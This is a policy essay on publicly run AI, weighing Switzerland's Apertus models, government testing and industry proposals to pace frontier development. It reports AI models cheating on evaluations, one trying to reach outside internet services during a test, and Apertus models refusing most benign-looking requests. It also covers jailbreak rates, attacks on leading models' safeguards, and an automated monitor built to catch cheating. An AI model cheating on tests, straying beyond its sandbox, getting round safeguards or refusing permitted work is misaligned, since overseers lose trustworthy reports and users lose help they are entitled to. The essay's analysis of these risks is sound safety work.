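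Age is probably a proxy for how a company trains its models. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them trying to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. It also reports AISI's view that cheating depends largely on training methods, not only on a model's capability.

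Small models can also be hard to misuse. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the current version of Switzerland's public model, compares how often several models complied with harmful requests. Many of the requests used jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. A model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters complied 1.6 per cent of the time, while an older one from Meta with 70 billion complied 39.2 per cent of the time.

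So a public service could be cheap and reasonably safe if it chose its model carefully, but it would have fewer models to choose from than a company would. To run a model on its own machines, it would need an open-weight one, and the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs.

This matters much more for agents than for text chat, because a chatbot that can only write text cannot delete anyone's files. An older model may also do less damage when it cheats. AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

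### The claimed gains, tested on Apertus

Supporters of public AI expect it to be safer because a public developer has no need to keep people chatting or to sell them anything, and because outsiders can inspect how it trains its models. They also say a public developer gives governments experts who understand the technology they regulate. Apertus is a good test of these claims because so much of its training is public.

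Apertus shows no sign of being too agreeable and, if anything, refuses too many requests. Xu and colleagues measured how often it refused requests that merely resemble harmful ones. The smaller model refused 3.6 per cent of them after the first stage of training on example conversations, and 81.5 per cent after the later stages, which teach the model to prefer some answers to others. For the larger model, the rate rose from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Some of these requests deserve a refusal, so the true rate of needless refusals is lower.

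This is awkward for a public option, which is supposed to help people whom companies turn away. A public body has its own reasons to be overcautious, since a scandal over one terrible answer would draw more attention than a thousand useful ones. It would also face some pressure to keep people chatting, because an agency defending its budget might well cite the number of messages as evidence of success.

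The case for inspection is stronger. Anyone can learn from the technical report that only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first stage of that training taught refusals. Most of the safety training happens in later stages, most directly in one that trains the model to follow the project's published charter. Only the smaller of the two released models went through that stage, which a city choosing between them would want to know.

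The published test results include unflattering ones.

| Safety test (lower is better) | Smaller model, old version | Smaller model, new version | Larger model, old version | Larger model, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to harmful requests | 35.2% | 26.5% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| Wrote toxic text, several languages | 4.7% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 7.0% |

The smaller model gives in to plain harmful requests 1.3 per cent of the time, but jailbreaks written by people work 31.5 per cent of the time. The team used only three safety tests to guide training and kept the others as an independent check, which makes it less likely that the models simply learned to pass the tests.

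Toxic text became more common in the new version, which is a particular concern for a project that emphasises smaller languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested how the first version handled harmful content in 12 languages and found fairly small differences between the languages.

Before each release, reviewers test the models by hand for the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons or child sexual abuse, and a single bad result can stop the release. The team does not publish its criteria because they could help criminals, but it will provide the review on request.

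None of the review's nine headings mentions suicide or self-harm, though the one on harmful health advice may cover them. Testers also found that the models followed instructions poorly over several turns of conversation. A service for people in crisis would need much more testing in both areas before using Apertus.

Tan and colleagues want governments to require audit access as a condition of public funding. They cite a scale of four assurance levels, from limited outside testing to checks strong enough for an international treaty, and think public AI could start at the third or fourth. They also warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot keep up the testing and monitoring. Even if an inspector can find a fault in Apertus, fixing it still requires funding.

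AISI shows that a government can acquire a good deal of expertise without owning a model. Its researchers built an automated monitor that reads everything a model does during a test, and improved it to reduce false alarms. They also checked it against known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses. In one test, a model given a broken task tried to reach internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alarm.

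A tester depends on the developer's cooperation. Tan and colleagues point out that companies can watch what auditors do and withdraw their access, and that auditors often cannot confirm which version of a model they are testing. A developer can also see when a behaviour appears during training, as the Apertus team did when it traced most of the jump in refusals to one stage. A government could learn such things from a modest open model, so regulators' need for expertise is a weak argument for building a frontier model.

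### Older models or a public frontier laboratory

The dangers of public AI depend heavily on what the government builds. It could run older or smaller models that others have released, or set up a frontier laboratory to train models as capable as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

One objection to a public frontier laboratory is that it would add another developer to a race. When more rivals are close behind, a leading company has less time to test a model before someone overtakes it. A new developer also gives criminals another set of safeguards to try, and someone who wants help with a weapon can use the model with the weakest ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on four leading models under the same conditions. The attacks failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro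 for less than $300 each.

A public laboratory would have no investors pressing it to release first, but governments also race one another, and some people want public AI for national security. A stronger argument in its favour is that it could copy defences that already work. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known remedy, and it has published a minimum standard made up entirely of protections that developers already use. But even a laboratory with perfect safeguards would put pressure on its rivals to hurry.

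The objection hardly applies to a service that runs released models. Apertus started roughly two years behind the frontier, so OpenAI is unlikely to rush because of it. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the larger Apertus 1.5 scores 56.7 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the old Meta model of the same size, which people can already download.

Another danger is that nobody can recall open weights after publishing them, and users can retrain an open model to stop refusing. The Apertus team planned for this by giving outside testers versions with the refusals removed, to learn what the models could do if misused. People who download the models have to accept a usage policy, but this will not stop a determined criminal. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against deliberate misuse is the models' limited abilities.

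That is a sensible defence for Apertus, but a frontier laboratory couldn't rely on it. The defence also weakens as the models improve. Both Apertus models scored about 2 percentage points higher on the weapons-related test than their predecessors.

A public frontier laboratory could instead keep its weights private and let approved inspectors examine them. This would greatly reduce the danger but give up much of what supporters want, since a canton or hospital could no longer run its own copy. A service that uses models already in circulation does not face this choice, because anything it publishes is already available elsewhere.

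### Surveillance, propaganda and a government that regulates itself

A public chatbot would hold sensitive records even if it ran a small model. If many of its users were high-risk, their conversations would often be about drugs, debts, immigration problems and suicidal thoughts, and reviewers would have to read some of them. This supervision would protect those users, but it would also create records that the police might want.

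A company can go to court to challenge a government demand for its users' conversations, whereas one public agency might hand records to another without anyone outside hearing about it. A public service could protect users better by deleting conversations quickly, requiring a court order for any other use, and letting libraries and clinics run the model on their own machines so that no central record exists. Local copies would make specialist supervision harder, so a service for people in crisis would probably have to keep some records.

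Propaganda is a danger with any model that many people use. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues from the history of state control over communications technology that such control threatens competition, innovation and free speech. He would prefer broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against a dominant public laboratory, or against the government owning half of every large AI company, which is one of his main targets. It is much weaker against a city that offers one chatbot among many.

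Openness offers some protection, since critics of Apertus can read its charter and retrain the model if they disagree. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a slant. The new models sometimes name another company as their developer, especially in less common languages. The team checked the later training data but found no explanation. Xu and colleagues suspect the error came from AI-written text. Outsiders could easily miss a deliberate slant, given that the models' own developers couldn't trace this accidental error.

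A government that both runs and regulates AI also has a conflict of interest. It might excuse its own service's failures, or write rules that burden its rivals. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress voted in 1974 to split the commission. The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to separate bodies, as the United States does with the Postal Service and its regulator. Tan and colleagues propose a similar separation for audits of public AI.

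Separate bodies would probably be enough for a modest chatbot, whose failures would embarrass a minister but not threaten national strategy. With a frontier laboratory, the regulator might have to halt a project that the government had spent billions on and its military had come to depend on. A law can make the regulator formally independent, but it is hard to know in advance whether that independence would survive such a decision.

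### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In November 2026 the heads of two leading companies proposed ways to control the pace of frontier development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each frontier laboratory. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

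A public service built on older or smaller models would probably fall outside such a law if legislators defined frontier laboratories carefully. The waiting period would give the service a little time to catch up, though two or three months is short compared with a two-year lag.

A public frontier laboratory would have to obey the same rules, or companies would ask why they should wait while a government rival continued. Governments might be tempted to exempt it on national security grounds. If it did comply, it could train some of the experts the law would require, but evaluators placed inside companies would gain much of the same experience without the government adding a competitor.

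OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

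Whatever its faults, perplexity is simple to calculate from a model's weights, so outsiders could check an open public model against a limit. The laboratory would find it much harder to show that its safeguards were adequate, because users can remove them. A public laboratory that reached a limit would therefore probably have to stop publishing its weights or stop advancing its models.

At present this would concern only a public frontier laboratory. But if the limits held companies back for several years, slower public projects such as Apertus could eventually reach those limits too. The projects would then need another defence against misuse, because they could no longer rely on being less capable.
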